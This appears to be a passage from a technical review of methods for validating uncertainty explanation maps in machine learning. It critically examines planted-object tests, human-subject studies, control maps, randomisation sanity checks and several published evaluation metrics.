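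The ball must appear in the test photos but not in the gap network's training photos. *Generating the Ground Truth* (2023) instead hides a feature that helps determine the labels, and calls the resulting uncertainty epistemic, in contrast to the aleatoric uncertainty from random label changes. But if the network never gets the hidden feature, even at test time, more examples of the same kind won't reduce this uncertainty, so it is aleatoric under the definitions used here.

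The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Train each network several times from different random starting points, with balls of several colours, some close to the colour of the animals and some not.
2. Check the scores before looking at the maps. If the ball doesn't raise vacuity in the gap network, the test can't judge the vacuity map. This may well happen, since an unfamiliar object can leave a network just as confident as before.
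3. Erase the ball from the test photos. Vacuity should fall in the gap network and dissonance should fall in the conflict network.
4. For each photo, compare the ball's rank on the map with its rank on the familiar network's map. If the two networks treat the ball alike, it should rank higher in the first about half the time. With 200 photos the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a convincing result needs to be above 57%.
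5. Make the same comparison with the maps exchanged, so that the vacuity map faces the conflict network and the dissonance map faces the gap network. If the vacuity map ranks the ball higher in 90% of photos for the gap network and 88% for the conflict network, it finds the ball but can't tell which kind of problem it causes.

The conflict network puts the whole conflict in one object, so the grid of cats, dogs and grass is still needed to test whether a map can show conflict between evidence from two objects that are some distance apart.

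The last step tests whether more data would help in the marked regions. Bley and colleagues use explanations of uncertainty to decide which training data to add, and report that this makes the model more accurate. The tester would add correctly labeled photos with balls to the gap network's training set and retrain the network. Vacuity should then fall to its ordinary level, and the vacuity map should stop marking the ball. If vacuity falls but the ball stays marked, the map is responding to how the ball looks rather than to a lack of evidence.

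## Testing maps with people and in use

A map that finds a planted conflict may not help anyone, and people may like a map that is wrong about the network. Researchers who test maps with people or in use have asked four separate questions:

| Question | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| Does the map match where people see ambiguity? | The map looks reasonable |
| Can people predict the model's uncertainty from it? | The map carries information about the model |
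| Do people make better decisions with it? | The map, or something shown with it, is useful |
| Does acting on it improve the model? | The map, or the procedure around it, is useful |

Only the test of predicting the model's uncertainty directly tests whether a map is faithful, because the correct answers come from the network itself. In the other tests, an unfaithful map can do well for reasons unrelated to what determines the score.

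### Comparing maps with human annotations

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, such as what colour a fire hydrant is. For some of these questions, researchers have maps of where people looked to find the answer, so they can easily compare a model's heatmap with a human one.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compared their saliency maps with human maps on 1,374 pairs of images and questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.136, against zero for random maps. In *U-CAM*, Patro, Lunayach and colleagues (2019) work on the same task but make their heatmaps from gradient-based estimates of the model's certainty.

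A high correlation between certainty-based maps and maps of where people look would show that the certainty-based maps overlap with the regions people need to answer a question. But people asked about a hydrant's colour look at the hydrant even when the colour is obvious, so the human maps don't show where anyone was unsure. If glare in a corner of the photo made the model uncertain, a faithful uncertainty map would mark the glare and so correlate less with the human map.

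Wang and Vasconcelos (2019), in *Deliberative Explanations*, come closer to annotating ambiguity. Their method lists a network's "insecurities", each consisting of an image region and the two classes the network confuses there. They check these against annotations of object parts and their attributes. For example, if two bird species both have a yellow belly, the belly is a region where confusing them makes sense. They find that the insecurities correlate with regions whose attributes several classes share. In *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (2023), they combine this method with explanations of why the network didn't choose another class.

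The annotations describe the species, though, not what the network used. The most accurate explanations in the 2019 paper relied on difficulty scores that don't come from the classifier's own output. Those scores may be good for finding regions that are hard to classify, but a map based on them explains less of this classifier's uncertainty score. Shared attributes also cover only conflict within one region. In the Statue of Liberty photo, the statue and the parachutist share no attributes that would make either ambiguous, so a map that correctly marked both would score poorly.

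### Why a convincing map can be wrong

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, give an example of a model that calls a dump truck a pickup. The model's attention map, which shows the parts of the image it weighted most heavily, marks the truck. A person who sees this map may conclude that the model's answer is correct because the map marks the right object.

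Participants in the study by Ray and colleagues expected correct answers more often when the map marked relevant regions. But the maps were almost equally relevant whether the model was right or wrong, with average correlations with human maps of 0.32 and 0.31. Ray and colleagues then trained a map to imitate the human ones, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.54. The new maps looked much more sensible, even when the model was wrong.

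An uncertainty map could mislead people in the same way. People expect blurred or hidden parts of an image to cause uncertainty, so a map that always marked those parts would look convincing even if the network's score depended on the background.

### Predicting the model's uncertainty

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict a model's uncertainty with the help of CLUE, which alters inputs so that the model is more certain about them. For the main study, they used two tabular datasets, one on law students' academic performance and the other on whether defendants reoffend.

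Each question showed one case where the model was uncertain and one where it was certain. Participants then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third case. Forty machine learning graduate students, in four groups of ten, each answered 18 questions. The groups differed only in how the researchers chose the certain example. It came from CLUE, a person who matched it to the uncertain one by hand, a random draw, or local sensitivity, which takes a single step along the gradient of the uncertainty.

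The published percentages imply that the model was certain about ten of the 18 test cases and uncertain about eight. That makes it possible to calculate how often each group answered "uncertain":

| Source of the certain example | Correct overall | Correct when the model was certain | Correct when it was uncertain | Answered "uncertain" (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% | 59% |
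| Chosen by a person | 62% | 38% | 93% | 76% |
| Random | 62% | 31% | 100% | 83% |
| Local sensitivity | 53% | 21% | 93% | 85% |

The model was uncertain in 44% of cases, and every group answered "uncertain" more often than that. This is understandable, because a pilot participant had paired each test case with a similar uncertain example. CLUE helped by making people less likely to assume that a similar case must also be uncertain. With local sensitivity, people scored below the 56% they would have got by always answering "certain".

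CLUE's lead of 20 percentage points over its closest competitor is large, but the published p-values exaggerate the certainty. Antorán and colleagues report a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ for CLUE against local sensitivity. Treating all 180 answers in each group as independent gives nearly the same value, although they came from only ten people. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that some observations may be dependent. An analysis by person would probably still show an advantage for CLUE, but with a much larger p-value.

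This study tested pairs of table rows with the differences in red, so it doesn't validate a heatmap. A smaller study used images. For it, Antorán and colleagues kept only the fours, sevens and nines from MNIST and removed 520 sevens that had a dash through the stem or resembled ones that did. They also removed fours with a closed top. The resulting model was uncertain about such digits because its training data contained hardly any, so this is a rare test with people in which the uncertainty is known to come from a gap in the training data.

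Five graduate students saw example digits labeled as certain or uncertain, then predicted the labels of new digits with 67% accuracy. Five others also saw how CLUE would change the uncertain digits, and reached 88%. Some of this gain may come from having more examples, because the second group saw more pictures and no group received ordinary certain digits in place of CLUE's. CLUE also performed at chance in the patch-swap test on photos of house numbers, so its success with digits may not carry over to photos.

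*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study with 180 crowd workers. Half saw predictions of people's income, and half saw predictions of whether employees would leave their jobs. In each half, 30 people got no explanation, 30 got a table showing how the model's confidence would change if some details were different, and 30 got the same kind of information as a graph. In ten tasks, participants had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about.

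Both explanations improved scores significantly in both halves. But the test partly measured whether participants could read the explanation. In the paper's example, the explanation gives the model's confidence for one person as 91.5% if divorced, 94.4% if never married and 43.6% if married, and the question then presents three people who differ only in marital status. Participants with the explanation could almost read off the answer, while the control group saw no confidence scores. A fairer control would have shown the same number of confidence scores for ordinary cases.

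The scoring also rewarded caution. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and choosing "I don't have enough information to decide" earned 0. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Someone who answered every task and was right 60% of the time would average −0.2 points per task and finish below someone who never answered. The scores mix knowledge of the model with willingness to guess, and reporting the two separately would help.

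Le and colleagues also found that, on the income task, people trusted the model more with the graph than with the table, although their scores weren't significantly different. This is a good reason not to use trust as evidence that people understand a model.

### Deciding whether to rely on an answer

In practice, people use uncertainty mainly to decide whether to accept the model's answer. Ray and colleagues tested this by asking crowd workers whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some workers also saw an "error map". To make it, the researchers trained a second network to predict when the first would fail, and then applied Grad-CAM to that prediction. The error map is therefore close to an uncertainty map, although it explains a different network from the one that answers the question. These are the shares of correct judgments:

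| What people saw | All answers | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Standard attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Selected attention map and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Humanlike attention map and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The attention map alone didn't help. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) similarly found that attention maps and Grad-CAM gave no statistically significant improvement over instant feedback alone, whether people were predicting the model's failures or its exact answers.

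Adding error maps raised overall accuracy by only about three percentage points, although Ray and colleagues describe the improvement as 30%. With the selected attention map, people recognised failures 11 points more often but successes 4.5 points less often, so part of the change was that they became more suspicious overall.

The second network predicted failure with about 70% accuracy. People shown only its prediction, "probably right" or "probably wrong", could have matched that accuracy by always agreeing with it, but the study had no such group. On these figures, turning the prediction into a heatmap may have lost more information than it added.

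Ray and colleagues also show that a fake map can beat real ones on their proposed automatic helpfulness score, which is high when maps look more relevant for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Their best real attention map scored 3.87. A fake map scored 14.51 by showing a blob in the centre when the second network predicted success and random noise when it predicted failure. Such a map would probably help people decide, but the location of its bright pixels would not explain anything about the image.

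*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) explains uncertainty from conflicting evidence in words rather than maps. Its system, also called CLUE but unrelated to the earlier one, gives a language model a claim and two pieces of evidence, finds passages that agree or disagree, and generates an explanation of how they affect the model's certainty. Twelve people each ranked three versions of the explanation for ten claims, one from an ordinary prompt and two from variants of the new method.

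Participants ranked the new explanations slightly better on average. For helpfulness, the average ranks were 2.03 for the ordinary prompt and 1.89 and 1.87 for the new variants, where 1 is best. With 120 rankings, the difference in average rank between two equally good versions would have a standard error of about 0.13. The largest advantage on any of the five criteria was 0.22, less than two standard errors. Agreement between participants was low to moderate.

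Sun and colleagues measured faithfulness separately from the ranking, by inserting random words into the input and checking whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the model's entropy. The variant that did best on this test ranked slightly below the other new variant when people judged overall quality. The difference in rank was only 0.02, so it doesn't show that people prefer less faithful explanations, but it is a reason to measure both faithfulness and people's preferences. Sun and colleagues note that their method covers conflicting evidence but not insufficient evidence.

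None of these studies tested maps of missing and conflicting evidence separately, and none recruited clinicians, so they can't show whether the two maps that Jeong and colleagues propose would help a doctor read a brain scan. A doctor might repeat the scan if evidence is missing and ask a colleague if it conflicts, but the distinction would help only if the doctor could tell from the maps which to do.

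### Retraining with maps as attention

Wang and colleagues tested whether their uncertainty maps could improve a classifier. They trained it on small samples of 500 to 4,000 images and used the maps to strengthen some of its internal features. If $M$ is the uncertainty map, each feature is multiplied by

$$1 + \alpha A, \qquad A = M(1 - M)$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. These are the resulting accuracies, averaged first over MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and then over CIFAR-10 samples of 1,000 to 5,000 images:

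| Map used as attention | Four datasets | CIFAR-10, five sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 51.42% | 50.49% |
| Integrated gradients | 50.65% | 50.10% |
| δ-CLUE | 50.43% | – |
| Blur integrated gradients | 50.29% | 47.53% |
| Plain gradients | 49.71% | 46.04% |
| FullGrad | 49.67% | 47.79% |
| SmoothGrad | 49.41% | 43.72% |
| CLUE | 49.29% | – |
| No attention | 48.77% | 47.88% |

Wang and colleagues' own method, UA-Backprop, raised average accuracy on the four datasets by 2.65 percentage points. Every other map also raised accuracy compared with using no attention, by an average of 1.15 points. On SVHN, integrated gradients and δ-CLUE located swapped patches no better than chance, yet they raised accuracy from 60.6% to 64.3% and 62.7%, respectively. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a map marks the right places. Wang and colleagues didn't try a random map in this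 test, though they did in the blurring test.

With more CIFAR-10 data, four of the six maps tested did worse on average than no attention. UA-Backprop still helped, but its lead over integrated gradients shrank to 0.4 points, and integrated gradients did better with 3,000 and 5,000 images.

The formula is also open to doubt. Wang and colleagues designed $A$ to be small for unimportant background, where $M$ is near 0, and for the most problematic regions, where it is near 1. But they first normalise the map with a softmax, which makes its values add up to 1 over all pixels, so at most one pixel can exceed 0.5. For all the others, $A$ rises with $M$, so the method strengthens the regions that the map marks as uncertain instead of filtering them out as intended.

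The changes should also be tiny. $A$ can't exceed 0.25, so no feature changes by more than 5%. In a 32-by-32 image, the average value of $M$ is about 0.001, so the typical change is about 0.02%. Yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 training images rose from 31.6% to 36.5%. Increasing $\alpha$ tenfold raised it only to 37.8%. Either the code rescales the maps in a way the paper doesn't describe, or something other than the attention weights explains much of the gain.

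The type of uncertainty made little difference either. On CIFAR-10, maps of aleatoric uncertainty gave 37.4% and maps of epistemic uncertainty 36.5%. A retraining test like this one couldn't show that a method separates missing from conflicting evidence.

A map of missing evidence seems more naturally suited to choosing new training data, as Bley and colleagues did with their explanations. Increasing the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 1,000 to 2,000, without any attention, raised accuracy by 15 points, about three times as much as the maps did.

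To find out whether the locations the map marks matter, a tester could compare three equally large sets of new training images: one with the features the map marks, one with the highest overall uncertainty scores, and one chosen at random. If the map marks a ball next to a dog, for example, the first set would contain more balls. If the images with the highest scores improve the classifier as much as the first set does, the map has added nothing to the score.

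### A study that could show whether a map is faithful

In a better study, people would use a map to predict what the network will do when part of the image changes. The tester can check their predictions by running the network on the changed image.

1. **Prepare the questions.** For conflicting evidence, mark two regions of similar size in each photo and ask which one, if covered, would lower dissonance more. For missing evidence, put grey boxes over two regions and ask which box, if removed, would lower vacuity more. Run the network on both versions and keep photos where the difference is clear.
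2. **Include surprising answers.** Most people would guess that a box over a dog's muzzle matters more than one over the sky. Run a pilot without maps, and make sure that in about half the photos the network's behaviour contradicts the most common guess. A map that merely looks sensible will fail on these photos.
3. **Assign people at random to one of three groups.** One group sees no map, one sees the real map, and one sees a misleading map in which the values of the two regions have been exchanged. Use the same colour range for both maps, and tell participants about the misleading maps afterwards.
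4. **Test the two kinds of evidence.** A fourth group sees the real vacuity and dissonance maps with their labels exchanged. If these people predict both scores as well as people who see the correct labels, the separation isn't helping them.
5. **Add a decision.** Let participants accept the model's answer, pay a little to remove a box, or pay more to ask an expert. Include a group that sees the vacuity and dissonance scores as numbers without a map, since the numbers may be all that people need.

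The misleading map separates a map that people ignore from one that they follow. Suppose people are right 55% of the time without a map:

| | No map | Real map | Misleading map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map is right on 80% of photos, people follow it 60% of the time | 55% | 70% | 34% |
| Map is right on 50% of photos, people follow it 60% of the time | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Map is right on 80% of photos, people ignore it | 55% | 55% | 55% |

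If people follow the map with probability $f$ and it is right with probability $a$, the gap between the real and misleading maps is $f(2a - 1)$. A gap of zero could mean that the map is uninformative or people ignored it, so the tester should also record how often people's answers agree with the map.

Before collecting data, the tester should fix the main outcome, the number of participants and the rules for excluding them. The main outcome should preferably be the share of correct predictions with the real map compared with no map. Trust, satisfaction and speed can be secondary outcomes.

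Ten people per group is probably too few. Suppose each person answers 40 questions and people's underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. The study would then need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With ten per group, the improvement would have to be about 14 points for the same chance of detection. The analysis should treat answers from the same person as related, and also answers about the same photo, because a few unusual photos could otherwise determine the result.

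## Comparing against controls and handling tests that disagree

A map that removes 60% of a classifier's uncertainty in a deletion test may be good, or the test may be easy. To find out, a tester has to run the same test on control maps, which are either worthless or have nothing to do with uncertainty. Four are worth including in every validation:

| Control | How to make it | What it means if the uncertainty map does no better |
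|---|---|---|
| Random map | Random numbers, smoothed until the map is as coarse as the real one | The marked places may not matter |
| Edge detector | A standard edge filter, with no network involved | The map may only show where the image has detail |
| Ordinary saliency map | The same saliency method applied to the predicted class, tried in both directions | The map adds nothing about uncertainty |
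| Map from a randomised network | The same formula after random numbers replace the trained weights | The map doesn't depend on what the network learned |

### The random-map comparison of 2023

Wang and colleagues compared UA-Backprop with a random map in their blurring test. They gave each pixel a random value between 0 and 1 and blurred at most 2% of the pixels, starting with the highest values. The table shows how much of the epistemic uncertainty this removed:

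| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 64.8% | 62.5% |
| Random map | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The gap is far too large to be luck, but this random map was easy to beat. It picks isolated pixels from all over the image, about 16 of them on MNIST. Roughly four-fifths of an MNIST image is black background, where blurring usually changes nothing. All eight methods in the paper beat the random map on both datasets, even CLUE and δ-CLUE, which located swapped patches on SVHN no better than chance.

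A fairer random map would be as coarse as the real one, because coarseness alone can affect the score. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) blurred the maps from SmoothGrad, which are usually speckled, and repeated a deletion test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels. SmoothGrad's score improved from 0.447 to 0.185 (lower is better), moving it from last of eight methods to third, although the blurring added no information about the network. An easy way to get a random map of the right coarseness is to use the real map of a different image.

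### Edges and ordinary saliency

An edge detector is an important control for maps of aleatoric uncertainty. Wang and colleagues observe that their aleatoric maps tend to mark object boundaries, and that their total uncertainty maps look similar because the aleatoric part dominates. Images may well be ambiguous at boundaries, but an edge detector would mark them too. The blurring test covered only epistemic maps, so it doesn't show whether the aleatoric maps do any better than an edge detector.

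The paper's baselines also include no ordinary saliency map. It applies FullGrad, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients to the uncertainty score rather than to a class score. The most useful control for UA-Backprop would be an unweighted average of the saliency maps for all classes, because the method produces a weighted average of those maps and uncertainty affects only the weights.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the plain average might do well. They varied the temperature that controls how evenly the method spreads uncertainty over the classes. For an ensemble member that assigns equal probability to ten classes, raising the temperature from 0.50 to 0.70 lowers the share of a class's uncertainty that goes to its own saliency map from 45% to 32%. Yet the uncertainty removed changed only from 60.3% to 59.5% on SVHN and from 62.2% to 62.4% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues take this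 as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the weights hardly matter.

For a vacuity map, the obvious control is the ordinary saliency map in reverse. Jeong and colleagues didn't run this control, but their results allow a rough version of it. They count a vacuity map as better the further its ΔAOPC falls below zero. Reversing the removal order of the belief map, which is an ordinary saliency map, changes the sign of its ΔAOPC:

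| Dataset (FullGrad) | Vacuity map | Belief map in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.42 | −0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| SVHN | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| Imagenette | −0.12 | −0.53 |
| Brain scans | −0.04 | −0.13 |

The reversed belief map also wins with integrated gradients and SHAP, so it wins in all 15 combinations of dataset and saliency method. If both tests track belief, an ordinary saliency map read backwards beats the vacuity map by the paper's own standard. If the vacuity test tracks vacuity instead, the two columns are on different scales and can't be compared. Running the reversed belief map through the vacuity test would settle this.

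### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map even when no trained weights were left. Such a map can't explain anything the network learned, including what makes it uncertain.

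They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. On MNIST, their integrated gradients maps still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst could have taken them for real explanations.

The digit is visible because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and a starting image. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero if they kept the signs of the attributions, but stayed much higher if they used absolute values. This matters for uncertainty maps because many discard signs. UA-Backprop uses absolute values in its FullGrad step, and covariance maps that keep only the diagonal consist of variances, which are never negative. The tester should therefore compare the maps in the form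 that users will see.

It also helps to know how similar maps from two separately trained networks are. Suppose their correlation is 0.60, and the correlation between maps from a trained and a randomised network is 0.55. Training then makes little difference to the map, even though 0.55 alone might have looked like a big change.

Passing this check proves little, since a map of random numbers, redrawn each time, would also pass. A failure may have a technical cause. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from the saliency method SplitLRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after randomisation. The paper attributes this to exploding gradients and notes that critics have found shortcomings in the test. Whatever the cause, a user would see nearly the same map from a network with randomised weights.

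### Why agreement with other methods is weak evidence

Jeong and colleagues use integrated gradients and SHAP as "validation proxies", but both methods explain the predicted class. An uncertainty map that closely matches an ordinary saliency map, or its reverse, most likely adds nothing new. These methods are therefore controls that the uncertainty map should outperform.

Methods with different names can also perform the same calculation. Adebayo and colleagues point out that for ReLU networks without biases, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation and one version of DeepLIFT are both equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, so their agreement follows from the algebra.

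Even unrelated maps can agree because of the image. Suppose 80% of an image is black background that gets zero attribution in two maps, and each map gives the digit's pixels random positive values. The correlation is then almost entirely due to the background:

$$\rho = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.5^2}{0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.5^2 + 0.2 \times 0.2^2/12} \approx 0.98$$

Here 0.5 is the distance between the average ranks of the background and the digit, as a share of all ranks, and the last term is the variation in rank within the digit. The two maps are unrelated on the digit, but their rank correlation is 0.98. Leaving out the background would reduce the correlation to about zero.

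Disagreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper argues that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. A better cross-check for a vacuity map would be a method that works differently, such as covering one region at a time and recording the change in vacuity.

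### The evaluation framework of March 2026

Schiller and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to test uncertainty maps in several ways at once. They took four properties from Co-12, an existing list of twelve desirable properties of explanations, and added conveyance, which is specific to uncertainty. They measure the five properties with eight metrics:

| Property | Question | Metrics |
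|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does removing the top-ranked features lower uncertainty? | Feature flipping (a deletion test) |
| Consistency | Does the same input get the same map each time? | Repeatability, by cosine similarity and by rank correlation |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar maps? | Relative input stability |
| Compactness | Does the map concentrate on a few features? | Complexity |
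| Conveyance | Does added uncertainty show up in the map? | Relative rank improvement, and uncertainty conveyance similarity by cosine and by rank correlation |

Let $u$ be the map for input $x$. Four of the definitions are:

$$\text{repeatability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{sim}(u, u^m), \qquad \text{RIS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{u(x') - u(x)}{u(x)}\right\|}{\left\|\frac{x' - x}{x}\right\|}$$

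$$\text{RRI}_i = \frac{r_i - r_i'}{r_i}, \qquad \text{UCS} = \text{sim}(u, u_{\text{lin}})$$

Repeatability is the average similarity between the map and $M$ reruns with different random seeds. Relative input stability (RIS) is the largest ratio of relative change in the map to relative change in the input. It is computed from 50 altered copies $x'$ of the input, excluding any whose uncertainty differs from the original's by more than 0.05. Lower RIS is better.

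For relative rank improvement (RRI), the tester makes feature $i$ abnormal and compares its rank before, $r_i$, with its rank after, $r_i'$. Moving from tenth place to second scores 0.8. Uncertainty conveyance similarity (UCS) compares two versions of the map. The map being tested is made by switching off units in the network with dropout and measuring how much each attribution varies, while the approximation, $u_{\text{lin}}$, estimates that variation with a formula. Complexity is the entropy of the map, which is lower when the map concentrates on a few features.

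All the maps were of the covariance type and showed only the diagonal. Schiller and colleagues made them with Monte Carlo dropout and with dropconnect, which switches off connections instead of units. They used MNIST and a table of wines with 11 measurements each. For each dataset, they trained on five splits and evaluated 100 random samples per split.

They expected SHAP and LIME to do badly on the wine data, because both rely on random sampling, which breaks an assumption of the covariance method. This made the two methods a kind of control for the metrics. The results with dropout were:

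| Metric (better direction) | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower) | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability, cosine (higher) | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, rank (higher) | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| RIS (lower) | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity (lower) | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| RRI (higher) | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| UCS, cosine (higher) | 0.916 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
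| UCS, rank (higher) | 0.899 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

Most metrics rated SHAP and LIME worse, as expected, but feature flipping barely distinguished them, and SHAP had the best stability of all.

On MNIST, the rank version of repeatability was 1.000 for every method and RIS was close to zero. RRI was negative for every method, from −0.144 to −0.440.

### Checking the metrics themselves

Schiller and colleagues then checked their metrics by measuring whether the scores of two mapping methods rise and fall on the same samples (agreement between methods) and whether the methods rank in the same order from one sample to the next (ranking consistency).

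| Metric | Agreement, wine | Agreement, MNIST | Ranking consistency, wine | Ranking consistency, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | 0.821 | 0.036 | 0.845 | 0.261 |
| Repeatability, cosine | 0.076 | 0.213 | 0.646 | 0.328 |
| Repeatability, rank | 0.168 | 0.647 | 0.762 | 0.527 |
| RIS | 0.074 | 0.399 | 0.136 | 0.280 |
| Complexity | 0.279 | 0.656 | 0.766 | 0.553 |
| RRI | 0.293 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.025 |
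| UCS, cosine | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| UCS, rank | 0.064 | 0.410 | 0.862 | 0.847 |

They also measured how widely each metric's scores spread around their average. On MNIST, the standard deviation was about 22 times the average for RIS and eight times for RRI. Finally, they correlated the two conveyance metrics, RRI and UCS. The correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.09 on the wine data and were also near zero on MNIST.

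The high agreement of 0.821 for feature flipping isn't necessarily good, because it can mean that the score depends mainly on the wine and hardly at all on the map. The ranking consistency of 0.845 is also less impressive if it covers all ten combinations of mapping method and dropout type. In that case, consistency would be 0.76 even if every dropconnect map beat every dropout map and the order were otherwise random.

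### Complementary metrics or invalid ones

Schiller and colleagues conclude that the two conveyance metrics are complementary. RRI tests whether a map reacts to a feature that ought to cause uncertainty, while UCS tests whether it matches the technical mechanism. Low correlation would be expected if both metrics were valid and measured different things, but also if either were mostly noise.

Working out what simple maps would score helps to decide between these readings. For the wine data, Schiller and colleagues altered each of the 11 features in turn, so the starting ranks run from 1 to 11 for every sample. This fixes the average RRI in three cases:

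| Where the altered feature ends up | Average RRI |
|---|---|
| Always first | 0.73 |
| At a random rank | −0.65 |
| Always last | −2.02 |

Integrated gradients scored 0.719, close to the maximum, and SHAP scored −0.498, only slightly better than random. LIME scored −2.012, close to the minimum, so it must have ranked the altered feature last almost every time, which is too consistent to be noise.

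The near-perfect scores may result from arithmetic. To make a feature abnormal, Schiller and colleagues set it to four standard deviations above its average. On standardised data, a value of 0.5 would become 4. A method that multiplies gradients by inputs would then scale that feature's attribution by 8 and its variance by 64, even if the network's uncertainty stayed the same. A network with random weights might score just as well, which is easy to check.

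These extremes also undermine the correlation, because when nearly every sample has the highest or lowest possible RRI, little variation is left to correlate with UCS. And the correlation is across samples, so it doesn't show whether maps that score well on one metric score well on the other. For the five mapping methods on wine, the average RRI and the cosine version of UCS have a rank correlation of about 0.7 with dropout and 0.5 with dropconnect. On MNIST, the rank correlation is negative. With only four or five methods, neither result is firm, but the wine results hardly suggest that the two metrics measure unrelated qualities.

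RRI is harder to interpret on MNIST, because a fall in rank can lower the score far more than a rise can increase it. Suppose one pixel falls from rank 10 to 60 and five others rise from 400 to 100. The average is (−5 + 5 × 0.75)/6, or −0.21, although five of the six pixels rose. A negative average therefore doesn't prove that the maps usually missed the altered patches. Together with a ranking consistency of 0.025, this suggests that RRI is unusable on MNIST in its present form.

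Other metrics can give a worthless map a good score. SHAP's repeatability on wine is 0.964 by cosine but 0.005 by rank. Its complexity is 2.378, close to the maximum of ln 11 (2.398) for 11 features, so the map gives every feature nearly the same value. Two runs therefore look alike by cosine even though the order of the features is random. A flat map with about 19% random variation in each value would reproduce both the cosine and the complexity. A completely constant map would have perfect cosine repeatability and perfect stability.

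UCS mainly checks a calculation, by comparing two estimates of how much the attributions vary. Neither estimate includes the variance of the network's prediction, so UCS can be high even when the attributions cancel and the prediction never changes. With dropconnect, the gradient-based maps score about 0.99 on wine. This is unsurprising, because Schiller and colleagues applied dropconnect only to the last layer, where the approximation is essentially exact.

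The advice to use several metrics is sound, but the evidence that these eight complement each other is weak. Only feature flipping directly tests whether the marked features drive the uncertainty score, and Schiller and colleagues themselves doubt its reliability on MNIST. Repeatability and stability can help reject erratic maps, but not rank the rest. Averaging all eight into one score could hide a failure on the most important metric behind a good result on an easy one.

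Vandersmissen and Oramas found a similar problem with ordinary saliency maps. Across images, insertion and deletion scores had correlations of −0.64 to −0.72, and they concluded that the two metrics define a good explanation in opposite ways. Part of this negative correlation may come from differences between the images. If the network is very confident about an image, its confidence tends to stay high in both tests, which counts as good for insertion and bad for deletion. Comparing several maps of the same image avoids this effect.

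### Judging explanations without ground truth

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose an evaluation that uses neither correct maps nor altered inputs. They argue that an evaluation should depend on the input and the model, but not on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. They also point out that tests that alter inputs are circular, because for any such test one can design an explanation method that gets the best possible score by optimising what the test measures.

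Their alternative, AXE, asks whether the features an explanation marks as important are enough to predict the model's output. For each case, it works as follows:

1. Take the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the $k$ cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Check the prediction against the model's actual output.

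The score is the share of correct predictions. Suppose a model looks only at income. People with similar incomes get the same decision, so an explanation that marks income scores close to 1. If the explanation marks an unrelated feature instead, the neighbours chosen using that feature have mixed decisions, and the score is about 0.5 when the two outcomes are equally common.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that decide by race or gender but are built to hide this from LIME and SHAP. In all ten experiments, AXE scored accurate explanations higher than misleading ones. A metric that perturbs the important features did so in seven, and one that perturbs the unimportant features did so in three.

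AXE also has weaknesses. If income and postcode are closely related, an explanation that marks postcode will score well even if the model ignores postcode. The circularity also applies to AXE, since one could search for the features that best predict the output and call them the explanation. The published algorithm doesn't state that a case must not count as its own neighbour, but without this rule almost any explanation would look perfect when $k = 1$.

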